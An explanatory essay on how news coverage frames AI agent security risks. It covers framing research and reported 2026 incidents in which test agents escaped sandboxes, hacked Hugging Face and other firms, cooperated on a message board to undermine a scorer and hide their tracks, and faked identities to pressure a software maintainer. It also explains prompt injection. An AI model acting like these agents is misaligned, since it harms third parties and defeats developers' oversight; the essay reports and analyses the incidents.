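# How the news media tell the story of AI agent security risks

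## AI agents, their security risks and how news frames them

An AI agent is a system that takes actions by itself to complete a task, such as running code, browsing the web or sending messages. It is built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. People use agents to write software, answer mail and book travel, and companies give them access to files and accounts that only staff used to reach. That access creates security risks, which news media now regularly report on.

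Much of the reporting follows one of a few recurring storylines, each with a cause, a culprit, a scale of danger and a remedy. The story may be that an agent goes rogue, a swarm of agents organises itself, an attacker uses an agent as a weapon, an assistant makes a mistake or is tricked, a company fails to secure its product, or someone exaggerates the danger for profit.

### From chatbot to agent

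A chatbot answers a person's question with text, and the person carries out any action that follows. An agent works in a loop. Software around the model gives it a task and a list of tools. The model writes a request to use one of them, for example to open a file, and the software carries out the request and returns the result as text. The model then writes its next request, and the loop continues until the model reports that the task is complete or the software stops it. The same model can be used in both kinds of product, and the line between them is blurry because many chat products now search the web or run code while answering. A chatbot's error has little effect until someone relies on it, whereas an agent making the same error may already have deleted a folder or sent an email by the time anyone checks.

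In May 2026 the Associated Press added an entry on "AI agent" to its stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow. According to *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026), the AP describes agents as systems "designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution" and advises writers to explain what the technology does in the case at hand. The advice is sensible because the term covers both mail sorters and programs that search for security holes in other software. The definition could support blaming either the agent, because it acts "autonomously," or whoever set it going, because it acts "on behalf of" them.

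### Three routes to harm

An agent can figure in a security failure in three ways:

- **An outsider attacks the agent.** It belongs to someone else, and the outsider manipulates it into working against its owner.
- **An attacker uses the agent.** It does what its user wants, and what the user wants is to break into a network or defraud someone. This is misuse: harm that a person or state does by means of an AI system.
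- **The agent exceeds its authority.** Nobody asked for the harmful step, and the agent took it on the way to finishing its task. If the operators also cannot reliably direct, limit or stop the system, they face a loss of control.

Prompt injection is the usual way to attack an agent. An attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as a single sequence of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

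A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep a program away from outside systems. Developers test agents inside one so that a mistake or a staged attack doesn't damage real systems.

Each route needs a different fix. A developer can restrict what an agent does with text from strangers, a vendor can refuse or report hostile customers, and an operator can narrow an agent's permissions. But one event may involve more than one route. An attacker can use his own agent to write the email that misleads somebody else's, and an owner whose agent obeyed a stranger can fairly say that it exceeded its authority. On the first day, a reporter may know what data leaked but not by which route, and so may choose a storyline before there is evidence for it.

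### What a frame does

Communication researchers call that choice framing. The usual starting point is Entman's *Framing* (1993), which tried to bring together the scattered uses of the word. In Entman's definition, to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, to promote a particular reading. Information is more salient when it is easier to notice, find meaningful or remember. A writer can make it more salient through placement, through repetition, or by tying it to a symbol the audience already knows.

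Entman identifies four functions of frames: defining a problem, diagnosing its cause, making a moral judgement about the cause and its effects, and suggesting a remedy and predicting what it will do. Defining a problem means establishing what a causal agent is doing and what harms or benefits result. His example is the cold war frame in American foreign news, which presented certain civil wars as problems, identified communist rebels as the source, condemned atheistic aggression, and recommended American support for the other side. A single sentence can perform several of these functions, many sentences perform none, and a text may omit one or two.

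What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Entman illustrates this with an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. Of those told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it over a gamble, compared with 22 percent of those told that 400 people would die under the same programme. The experiment applies imperfectly to news, because its two descriptions are logically equivalent, whereas two news stories about the same leak usually contain different facts. A reader who reacts differently to the two stories may be responding sensibly to different information.

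Entman also argues that reporters can follow every rule of objective reporting and still convey one dominant frame, because scattering opposing facts through a story does not challenge the frame that organises it. A story with a headline about a machine in revolt keeps that frame even if an engineer quoted in the twelfth paragraph blames the agent's permissions. Citing the sociologist William Gamson, Entman adds that a frame can become attached to a single term, such as "affirmative action", after which anyone who uses another word risks sounding evasive. "Rogue" may be such a term for agents, though its meaning is disputed. Still, Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced any reader.

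### What people think about, and whom they blame

A separate line of research studies agenda-setting, the influence of news coverage on which issues people think important. The founding study is McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet committed to a candidate, and asked them to name the key issues as they saw them, regardless of what the politicians were talking about. Over nearly the same weeks, they collected political news from the nine newspapers, magazines and broadcasts that served the town, and sorted both the answers and the coverage into categories. Voters' emphasis on the issues correlated with that of major news items at 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match, and with that of minor items at 0.979.

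These correlations compare voters as a group with the media as a group, so they do not show that any one voter took a view of what mattered from any one newspaper. McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that the correlations do not prove agenda-setting. They argued against the possibility that the outlets were following the voters, noting that five of the nine were national and none of the others originated in Chapel Hill. It is harder to rule out that voters and editors were both following the candidates, whose emphasis the coverage partly reflected. Experiments deal with that problem better, because the researcher decides what people watch. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder ran two, reported in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, and concluded that television news strongly affects which problems viewers consider important.

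The first of those three, the political scientist Shanto Iyengar, later asked whom viewers hold responsible for an issue. He distinguished episodic coverage, which shows an issue through a particular person or event, from thematic coverage, which gives trends and background. FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017) illustrates the difference with two newspaper stories on childhood obesity. One is about an eight-year-old English boy who weighed 218 pounds and whose mother was investigated by the authorities for possible neglect. The other reports a survey in which 30 percent of American school districts had banned junk food from vending machines, up from 4 percent in 2000. Readers think about the mother in the first story and about schools in the second.

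In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), Iyengar found that people tended to name social causes, such as failed government programmes or economic conditions, after thematic reports on poverty, crime or unemployment. They were more likely to blame the poor after reports on particular poor people. In *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues* (1996), he concluded that television's reliance on episodic reports directs attention to private actors and makes elected officials less accountable. He also distinguished, in *How Citizens Think about National Issues*, between responsibility for causing a problem and responsibility for treating it. This distinction is useful for AI agents because a reader can blame a hacker for a leak and still expect the software company to prevent the next one.

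The finding is less firm than its fame suggests. Springer and Harwood (2014), in *The Influence of Episodic and Thematic Frames on Policy and Group Attitudes*, write that Iyengar's differences were in the predicted direction but not statistically significant. In the abstract of *Television News and Citizens' Explanations of National Affairs*, however, Iyengar (1987) describes people's explanations as "significantly influenced" by the framing. The two statements may refer to different comparisons.

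Springer and Harwood tested 197 American students, most of whom read an article urging the abolition of Social Security, the state pension. Students who read a version telling one retiree's story agreed with it more than those who read a version with statistics. The proposed explanation was that a personal story makes people think of retirement as an individual responsibility. The results supported this for a story about a retired chief executive, but not for one about a man leaving work with memory problems. It is hard to say why, since the students rated the two men as equally typical of older people.

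Evidence from outside the laboratory is even harder to reconcile with Iyengar's findings. Boukes (2022), in *Episodic and Thematic Framing Effects on the Attribution of Responsibility*, matched a large content analysis of Dutch news about the economic crisis of 2009–2015 to a survey panel of 3,270 people. Episodic coverage lowered the blame people put on individual citizens, the reverse of what Iyengar's poverty results would predict. Consistent with Iyengar, episodic coverage also lowered the blame people put on politicians and thematic coverage raised it, but mainly among people with right-wing economic views.

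*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) pooled 138 experiments on framing in general and found medium-sized effects on political attitudes and emotions, small effects where frames competed, and negligible effects on behaviour. News about agents usually reaches people with competing frames, so the effects of its framing are probably closer to small than medium.

None of this research was about machines. An episode about a poor family has an obvious individual in it, but an episode about an agent has several candidates, including the software itself. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combines millions of news articles and social media posts with 57 interviews with AI professionals, and lists assigning responsibility among the four main difficulties people face in making sense of AI. It also describes an ongoing contest between views of AI as a passive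 tool and as a humanlike mind. A reader who sees AI as a tool will probably hold the agent's owner or maker responsible, while one who sees a humanlike mind may blame only the agent.

### One leak, six headlines

In an invented case, a garden-supply firm uses two agents from the same vendor to handle its mail. An email arrives from an unknown address, asking for the customer list. The agent that sorts the mail marks the message as routine and passes it on. The agent that writes replies attaches a file with 4,000 names and addresses and sends it. The firm had instructed that agent in writing never to share customer data, but it had also given the agent the whole file and did not require an employee to approve attachments. Nobody has identified the sender, and no misuse of the list is known. A week later, the vendor cites the leak in an advertisement for a paid monitoring service.

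| Storyline | Headline | Cause | Culprit | Scale | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue agent | "AI agent defies orders, leaks details of 4,000 customers" | The agent broke a rule | The agent | Every firm that runs one, and worse as agents improve | Hold back agents until they obey |
| Swarm | "AI agents team up to ship out customer list" | Two agents passed work along with nobody watching | The pair | Grows with the number of connected agents | Limit and monitor traffic between agents |
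| Weapon | "Hacker turns garden firm's AI into data thief" | A hostile email | The stranger | Any firm that accepts email | Policing and stronger defences |
| Tricked or blundering assistant | "Gullible AI mails customer list to stranger who asked" | The agent took a request for an order | The assistant, half excused | One embarrassing leak, easy to repeat | Keep a person checking its work |
| Badly secured product | "Garden firm let AI send out customer data unchecked" | Full access and no approval step | The firm and its vendor | Every customer with the same settings | Better defaults, fines, liability |
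| Oversold danger | "One stray email, one more AI security product to buy" | A commercial interest in alarm | The vendor's marketing | Small: one list and no known harm | Independent evidence before new spending |

Each headline starts from something that happened, but several add claims nobody has established. "Defies" implies that the agent had the rule in front of it and disregarded it. "Team up" presents a routine hand-over as a plan. "Hacker" implies that the email's sender, whom nobody has found, meant harm, while "stray" implies that the same person did not. Some of these claims can be checked. The firm's logs could show whether the rule was in the text the agent was working from, and a search for the same email at other firms would reveal a good deal about the sender. Logs can't settle whether the firm should have required an approval step, because that is a judgement.

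The storylines also conflict less than their headlines do. The tricked assistant story and the badly secured product story can describe the same events and differ only in where they place the blame, so a reporter could use both in one article. But the rogue agent story and the weapon story disagree factually about whether the push towards the leak came from inside the system or from the stranger.

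All six are episodic. A thematic story would report how many firms let agents send attachments without approval and whether that number is rising. If Iyengar's pattern carries over, more of its readers would ask about rules for such products, but the Dutch results are a reason not to count on the pattern holding here.

Coverage of agents contains more storylines than these six, which were chosen because each recurs across several events and several outlets. Recurrence shows that a storyline is in circulation, but only content analyses of AI news can measure its share of the coverage.

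## The agent that goes rogue

The press describes an agent as "going rogue" when it acts outside what its operators authorised. Such stories dominated technology news in the summer of 2026, which annoyed some people. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, thought the AI companies' uncertain finances were a better subject. People who take the story seriously hold that systems trained to reach objectives already take harmful steps that nobody ordered, and that the danger will grow as the systems become more capable.

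### How training could produce it

Developers improve language models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The podcast host Robert Wiblin says companies reinforce models for being "very aggressive about solving the problems they've been given" or, more precisely, for convincing the company that the problem is solved. A model that finds a way to cheat can score as well as one that does the work. Developers call this reward hacking, and it is older than today's agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the example of a program that played a boat-racing game by collecting the same targets over and over, never finishing the course.

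An agent can cheat by getting into someone else's computers. The computer scientist David Krueger (2026) argues in *Rogue AI is already here* that developers can't simply write in a rule against this. He says they "grow" these systems through something like trial and error, rather than programming them line by line, and don't understand how the results work. He also argues that tests can show that a system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe.

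Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is the best-known advocate of the claim about the future. He runs a nonprofit concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI that outthinks people at everything. Katrin Bennhold of the New York Times interviewed him for a column that also ran in The Star as *When AI goes rogue* (2026). She wrote that advocates like Soares think the summer's hacks show agents willing to "grab useful resources" when it suits their purposes. This time the resource was internet access, and next it might be energy, computing power, or people who trust an agent and help it copy itself. "We're not there yet, but that's the trajectory we're on," Soares told her.

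Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made a more specific forecast after helping to investigate the July attack from inside OpenAI. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she compared the attack with the reward hacks publicly known six months earlier, which typically involved a single agent editing a test or looking at an answer file. In July, many agents worked on long projects to undermine the scoring and cover their tracks. The incident felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expected that within six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Later models might then join it and weaken the security meant to catch it.

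Her percentage is an impression that isn't based on any scale, and comparing the worst case known in winter with the worst known in summer gives only weak evidence of a trend. Her remark about detection is harder to dismiss. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, but the methods they worked on would also have altered records that human investigators read. Agents that tried to fool the investigators might leave much less evidence.

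### From Colossus to March 2026

Film-makers told this story long before anyone could build such an agent. IAP's *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) starts with *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), in which a supercomputer in charge of American nuclear weapons links up with its Soviet rival and concludes that it must control humanity to prevent war. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, becomes dangerous when its instructions conflict with its programming. Skynet, in *The Terminator*, wages war on the human race. HAL is the closest of the three to the events of 2026, because the trouble begins with its orders, but Skynet comes to mind more readily. When Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, one reader commented "Literally the plot of terminator 2", and another replied that it was Terminator 3. This fits Entman's point about symbols, since a writer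 can convey that the machine is the enemy just by mentioning Skynet.

Real systems began to provide examples in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him. Krueger recalls that most people weren't too worried because they knew it couldn't do these things. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported laboratory tests in which models attempted blackmail. A model handling email for an invented company read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, and it often threatened to expose him. Anthropic had written the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement. Krueger summarizes the company's research as finding AI systems "willing to kill to survive in testing", without mentioning how artificial the situations were.

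Krueger's essay, published in Fortune on 27 March 2026, rests on three incidents from outside the laboratory. One agent published an article attacking a software engineer who had rejected its code. Summer Yue, whose job at Meta was to make sure agents behave, watched her own agent delete her emails in bulk despite her commands to stop. A Chinese agent reportedly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Krueger argued that three incidents in three weeks were "a pattern" and not just "a curiosity."

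Whether the incidents form a pattern depends on how many agents were running in those weeks, and Krueger gives no figure. The incidents also differ greatly, and he says "we have no idea why" the third happened. He makes a better argument about this lack of knowledge, which is that AI developers had no duty to report such incidents or let outsiders investigate them, so nobody could say how common they were. Krueger is also a campaigner who founded Evitable, a nonprofit that wants to end the race to superintelligence.

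### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an intruder had spent a weekend in part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack driven from start to finish by "an autonomous AI agent system", with more than 17,000 recorded events. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The company did not know which model powered the agents. It wrote that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy", which suggests that a person was using the agents as a weapon.

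Five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking skills. For the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse and switched off its usual filters. The models got out of an environment with restricted network access and went looking for the test's solutions in Hugging Face's database. OpenAI's post called this "an unprecedented cyber incident" and described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution", but did not use the word "rogue".

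The next day, Deutsche Welle's headline, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), attributed the word "rogue" to the company anyway and turned several models into one. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported the same announcement without suggesting a revolt. It quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, who believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. A week later, a Fortune (2026) reporter compared Hugging Face's 23-page technical report to a "sci-fi novel".

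By 26 August, OpenAI was describing the incident in terms closer to those of the headlines. In its longer account, it called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". It accepted that today's models could cause a loss of control. It also reported that complex cheating had become more frequent during one of the training runs behind the main model and that the training had then reinforced it, which supported Wiblin's claim about training. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, published a separate inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It described a hack that lasted several days and involved, by Cotra's count, 700 agents.

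The August reports also corrected the early coverage's claim that the models broke in to steal the answers. Cotra found that most of the agents already had a way to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could undermine it. According to OpenAI, the agents had misjudged the scorer, and the attack did not improve their results.

OpenAI's list of its own failures does not read like a story of revolt. In late May, staff noticed an agent with forbidden internet access, but the people who handled a related security incident in July didn't grasp its significance. OpenAI was not running its usual monitoring on these tests, and it calculated that the monitoring in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved.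 Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Fortune's headline kept the story of revolt and added a complaint about the company. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also promised readers "what OpenAI still hasn't disclosed."

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. On 30 July it announced that in six of them Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations by then, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

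Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a mistake in the set-up. Each model had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a fictional target. Its instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access. The internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment.

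The models behaved differently once there were signs that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 acknowledged in its written reasoning that it had reached a real company, but carried on in all four of its runs. Across those runs, it extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 first wrote that publishing a malicious software package on a public registry would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then reasoned that it must still be in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, and published the package. Fifteen real systems ran it. An unreleased research model broke into one company, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

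Anthropic found no evidence of a model "pursuing a goal of its own". It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behavior doesn't match what its developers want. Anthropic was judging its own product, and this conclusion favors it, though it also said that Mythos 5's conduct fell short and that it was discussing an outside review with METR. The Opus 4.7 runs fit the conclusion least well. Anthropic says the model thought the real company was part of the challenge, but that reasoning appears in only two of the four runs.

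The Associated Press kept close to Anthropic's account. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, mentioned the testing in the headline and used "rogue" only for OpenAI's models. This distinction matches the facts, since OpenAI's models had broken out of their confinement, while Anthropic's had used a connection that people left open.

### Nineteen actions in a government test

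On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 "unsanctioned" actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

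AISI stressed that no model had escaped. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible by legitimate means, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where the prompt was correct. AISI couldn't yet say when the agents had recognised that their targets were real, or how far they had treated the situation as fiction. It asked readers to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance".

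Scientific American left most of that out of its headline, *AI agents went rogue again*, which continued "this time with a heap of deception". The word "again" links a test with open internet access to an escape from a closed one. Dunton (2026), writing for a British magazine for civil servants, kept the institute's own adjective in the headline *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. But the line beneath it has AISI saying that models "went rogue", a phrase its report does not use. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) attributed the same events to AISI rather than to the models, writing that it had "accidentally attacked other companies" while testing models with the safety filters off.

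Some readers also found the deception less remarkable than the headline made it sound. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist at Harvard, said in *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that all attackers use deception, so nobody should be surprised to find it in a model trained on material about attacks. That explains where the behaviour came from, but the maintainer would still have been deceived if he had accepted the code.

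### Meta and Google

Meta's case reached the public through a leak. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing people familiar with the matter, that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached another firm and changed its internal systems. In a Reuters report that ran in The Star as *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta attributed the model's internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular, the contractor in Anthropic's case. NPR (2026) reported on 8 August that the model got out through human error and "did not hack its way out of the sandbox".

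Other outlets ignored that difference. UKTN's *Rogue AIs are wreaking havoc, what is going on?* said that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all "gone rogue and independently escaped controlled conditions", which was true only of OpenAI's. It added that three such incidents in quick succession bordered on "a state of immediate emergency".

By early October, there were reports about Google's AI too. Willison quoted one headlined "Gemini Hacked Three Companies in First Known Breakout by Google's AI", about hacks in May during another test run by Irregular. "Breakout" implies that the model defeated its confinement, which had not happened in Irregular's tests of Anthropic's and Meta's models.

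The incidents seemed to come in quick succession partly because of when they were reported. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April and Google's from May, but neither became public until OpenAI's disclosure prompted others to look for similar incidents. The cases are also not independent, since one contractor was involved in several of them. The cluster is therefore only weak evidence that agents suddenly became more dangerous in July, and better evidence that earlier break-ins had gone unnoticed for months.

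### "GPT's first felony"

In her column in The Star, Bennhold is unusually open about how a journalist comes to adopt a storyline. When she met Soares in May, he was baffled that so few reporters were writing about the threat to human survival. She didn't write about it either, because mass unemployment and the politics of data centres seemed more pressing, and an article on the existential threat would have seemed to her "at best, premature, and, at worst, like scaremongering". The incidents of July changed her mind.

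She said OpenAI's models had caused alarm because they had acted without instructions to hack anyone and had broken out of an environment that was supposed to be sealed. Soares said the models had, on their own initiative, committed crimes for which a person would be severely punished. His description of this as "in a sense, GPT's first felony" was the most widely repeated phrase. The words "in a sense" matter because serious crimes normally require a guilty state of mind, and it is disputed whether a model has anything like one.

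The hedge soon disappeared. The Week's *How worried should we be about rogue AI agents?*, a press round-up published within days, stated without qualification in its subheading that frontier models had committed "their 'first felony'". It also changed Bennhold's meaning. She had observed that the attacks had started an intense debate about AI escaping human control, but The Week reported her as saying that such a debate was needed. By the autumn "felony" had become a joke, and Willison responded to the news about Google by remarking that Gemini had "finally caught up on Felony Bench".

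The hacks prompted Bennhold to write about extinction, though she called them "relatively harmless". They support only the first step of Soares's argument, that agents will break rules without being told to. The later steps, in which agents enlist people and replace humanity, are still a forecast.

### A problem without an upper limit

This storyline defines the problem as one of control, with no limit on the possible damage. A tricked assistant can do only as much damage as its permissions allow, but a rogue agent may bypass its permissions, and if Soares is right, each new model will be better at doing so. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* warned that the hacking and the fake identities "could be just the beginning".

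If developers can't make a model obedient or prove by testing that it is safe, fixing one faulty test environment solves little, and the obvious course is to stop making models more capable until they can. Krueger wants a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI development, enforced by controlling the chips it needs, and would consider prosecuting developers for endangerment. Soares wants an international agreement to slow down. In July, more than 1,300 executives, researchers and engineers, some of them from OpenAI and Anthropic, had asked the American government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" the most advanced work.

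Outside evaluation is the milder remedy, and people can support it without believing in a takeover. In a letter of 7 August about Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose. The letter mixes two storylines. It refers to "successful efforts by these models" to get online, as if they had all broken out, but it also rejects "misconfigurations" as an excuse, which puts the blame on people.

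### Tests with the safeguards off

Most of the 2026 cases come from tests that instructed an agent to hack. The developers had often removed the protections that customers get. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that the models in the company's own incidents and in AISI's were "intentionally running without cyber safeguards". OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure in the same kind of test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

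This objection is strong against headlines that leave readers worried about the assistant on their phone, but weaker against the storyline itself. Hugging Face and the organisations that Anthropic's models entered were real. Companies must run their newest models internally before releasing them to customers, and AISI singled out that setting for concern. Krueger's three incidents did not come from hacking tests, although the evidence about their causes is much poorer.

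The reported rates differ about two-thousandfold. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500, while AISI's 10 out of 122 are about one in 12. The figures aren't comparable, since Anthropic counted every run in which a model could have got online and AISI counted a single exercise with the internet deliberately open. But a reader who saw only "rogue" in both headlines wouldn't know that the rates were so different.

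Another group accepts the facts but rejects the idea that agents are rebelling. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, compare agents to the genies of folklore, who grant a wish as it was worded rather than as it was meant. King Midas starved after asking that everything he touched turn to gold. Similarly, an agent told to save money on a phone plan might cancel the plan. On this view, neither the people nor the model in the Hugging Face case was malicious, which makes the problem hard to guard against because a filter for bad instructions would not help when the instructions were fine.

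Schneier could check this against AISI's report because the institute had published the exact prompt. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) concludes that the models "didn't break any rules" but found loopholes in them. AISI's account partly supports this, since the institute had not told the agents to leave real people alone. But the agents did break the terms of service of GitHub, which hosted the software project, so Schneier's conclusion holds only for the rules in the prompt. The genie comparison also fits OpenAI's case imperfectly, because a literal-minded servant would have no reason to question whether an attack was authorized. One agent there wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and went on anyway, while others declined to join in.

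The genie and the rogue lead to different expectations. Schneier and Raghavan think it is safe to predict that models will get better at doing what people mean, as they have got better at resisting prompt injection. Cotra makes no firm forecast about that, but she warns that if scale, cooperation and deceptiveness jump again as they did last time, agents could try hard to keep a hidden operation running. Anthropic's incidents slightly support Schneier and Raghavan's prediction, because only the newest of the three models stopped, but Anthropic warned against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

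AISI's numbers are harder to interpret. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, while the other five models took no unsanctioned action in a combined 44 runs. This would support the claim that the danger grows with capability if those five were the weaker models. But the difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the strongest models of the summer, suggests that something besides capability matters, perhaps training or which runs had the faulty prompt. Schneier and Raghavan want developers to test every model regularly for the gap between what people ask and what they mean, which they call the Genie coefficient. Repeating such a test on successive models could show whether the gap is closing, but in July 2026 Schneier and Raghavan knew of no benchmark that measured it.

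## Swarms and societies of agents

Schneier and Raghavan's coefficient would score one model working alone. In another storyline, the danger comes from agents that find one another without anyone connecting them, share what they learn and divide up the work. When an operator stops a single misbehaving program, whatever it had worked out is usually lost. But if agents leave notes for each other, a later one can start where an earlier one finished, so stopping any one of them achieves little. A group can also try many approaches at once and continue after failures that would stop a lone agent. The group is therefore a greater threat than any single agent, and a developer who tests agents one at a time may never see that threat.

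### Moltbook

The storyline reached a wide audience around the end of January 2026 with Moltbook, a social network intended only for AI agents. The site called itself the "front page of the agent internet" and claimed to have 1.5 million agents. According to CTech's *The revolutionary AI social network is largely humans operating fleets of bots*, the uproar that weekend centred on unsettling conversations between the bots.

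Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, took the site seriously. In *Import AI 443*, he called it the first "agent ecology" to combine scale with the messiness of the real world. He asked what would happen once agents had a currency to trade in, or could pay people to do tasks for them. His questions were about what such a site might become, so they didn't depend on whether its posts were authentic.

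The cloud security company Wiz examined the site's database and found about 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million accounts, an average of 88 agents each. Roytburg (2026) wrote in Fortune on 2 February that the site was "mostly just a hall of mirrors". According to The Daily Wire, Gal Nagli, who led the work at Wiz, had registered about 500,000 of the accounts himself, because the site didn't limit how many one person could create. Without his accounts, the average drops to about 59.

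Moltbook also had no way to tell an agent's post from a person's. Fortune (2026) reported that Nagli found he could pose as any agent and rewrite any post. MIT Technology Review then traced many of the most popular posts to people posing as bots. According to a summary in Particle.news' *Moltbook's AI-Only Spectacle Unravels*, these included one that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had helped to spread, and the site had become "AI theater". The agents also conversed less than the totals implied. AISTR's *What Is Moltbook?* cites a calculation by David Holtz of Columbia University that 93.5 percent of the agents' comments got no reply.

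This is good evidence against a society of agents, but it doesn't show that people wrote most of the posts, because one person can own 88 agents that all run unattended. Roytburg, citing Wiz, wrote that the vast majority of the agents "were not autonomous at all", but a count of owners can't establish that. The site didn't check who was posting, so probably nobody can say what share of the posts came from agents.

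Within about a week, much of the coverage had shifted from the agents' strange society to the website's poor security. Wiz had been able to read users' email addresses, private messages and about 1.5 million tokens, the digital keys that prove an agent's identity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that someone with a token could act as the agent and insert malicious instructions. If other people's agents read and obeyed them, one attacker could redirect many agents without the agents organising anything. The hoax had exposed a different risk from large numbers of agents than the one in the first headlines. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Fortune (2026) that the site was a "wake-up call in many ways".

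### The message board at OpenAI

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July left much better evidence. Wijk and colleagues, the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, had about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and wrote, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent each other.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on its hacking test, each meant to work in isolation. Some had tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way. While looking for ways to cheat, these agents found traces of others in a shared store of software packages and began leaving messages there. Within hours of the first message on the main message board, more than 50 agents were posting. About 1,200 had taken part by 13 July, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more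 than 90 percent joined it.

The agents also developed a division of labour. The one that opened the main board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newcomer sent out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the newcomer. The agents adopted words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another, but they sometimes still came into conflict.

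Some experiments were possible only for a group. An agent would risk ruining its own task to learn something useful to the others, and "recruiters" looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. METR's investigators concluded that the agents on the board reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

The agents' main motive, as Cotra had said, was to learn how to trick the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found in the agents' written reasoning that some were also looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for credentials and computers that the group could use. The agents also wrote about helping their "peers", even while acknowledging that the attack was outside their task. The investigators did not report any aim beyond passing the test.

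The agents had inferred from the paper describing the test that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. It did not, so they could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Instead, the mistake spread on the board, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat the supposed check without finding a general way to do it. Sharing information made the group more capable, but it also spread errors, and Hugging Face was harmed as a result of this one.

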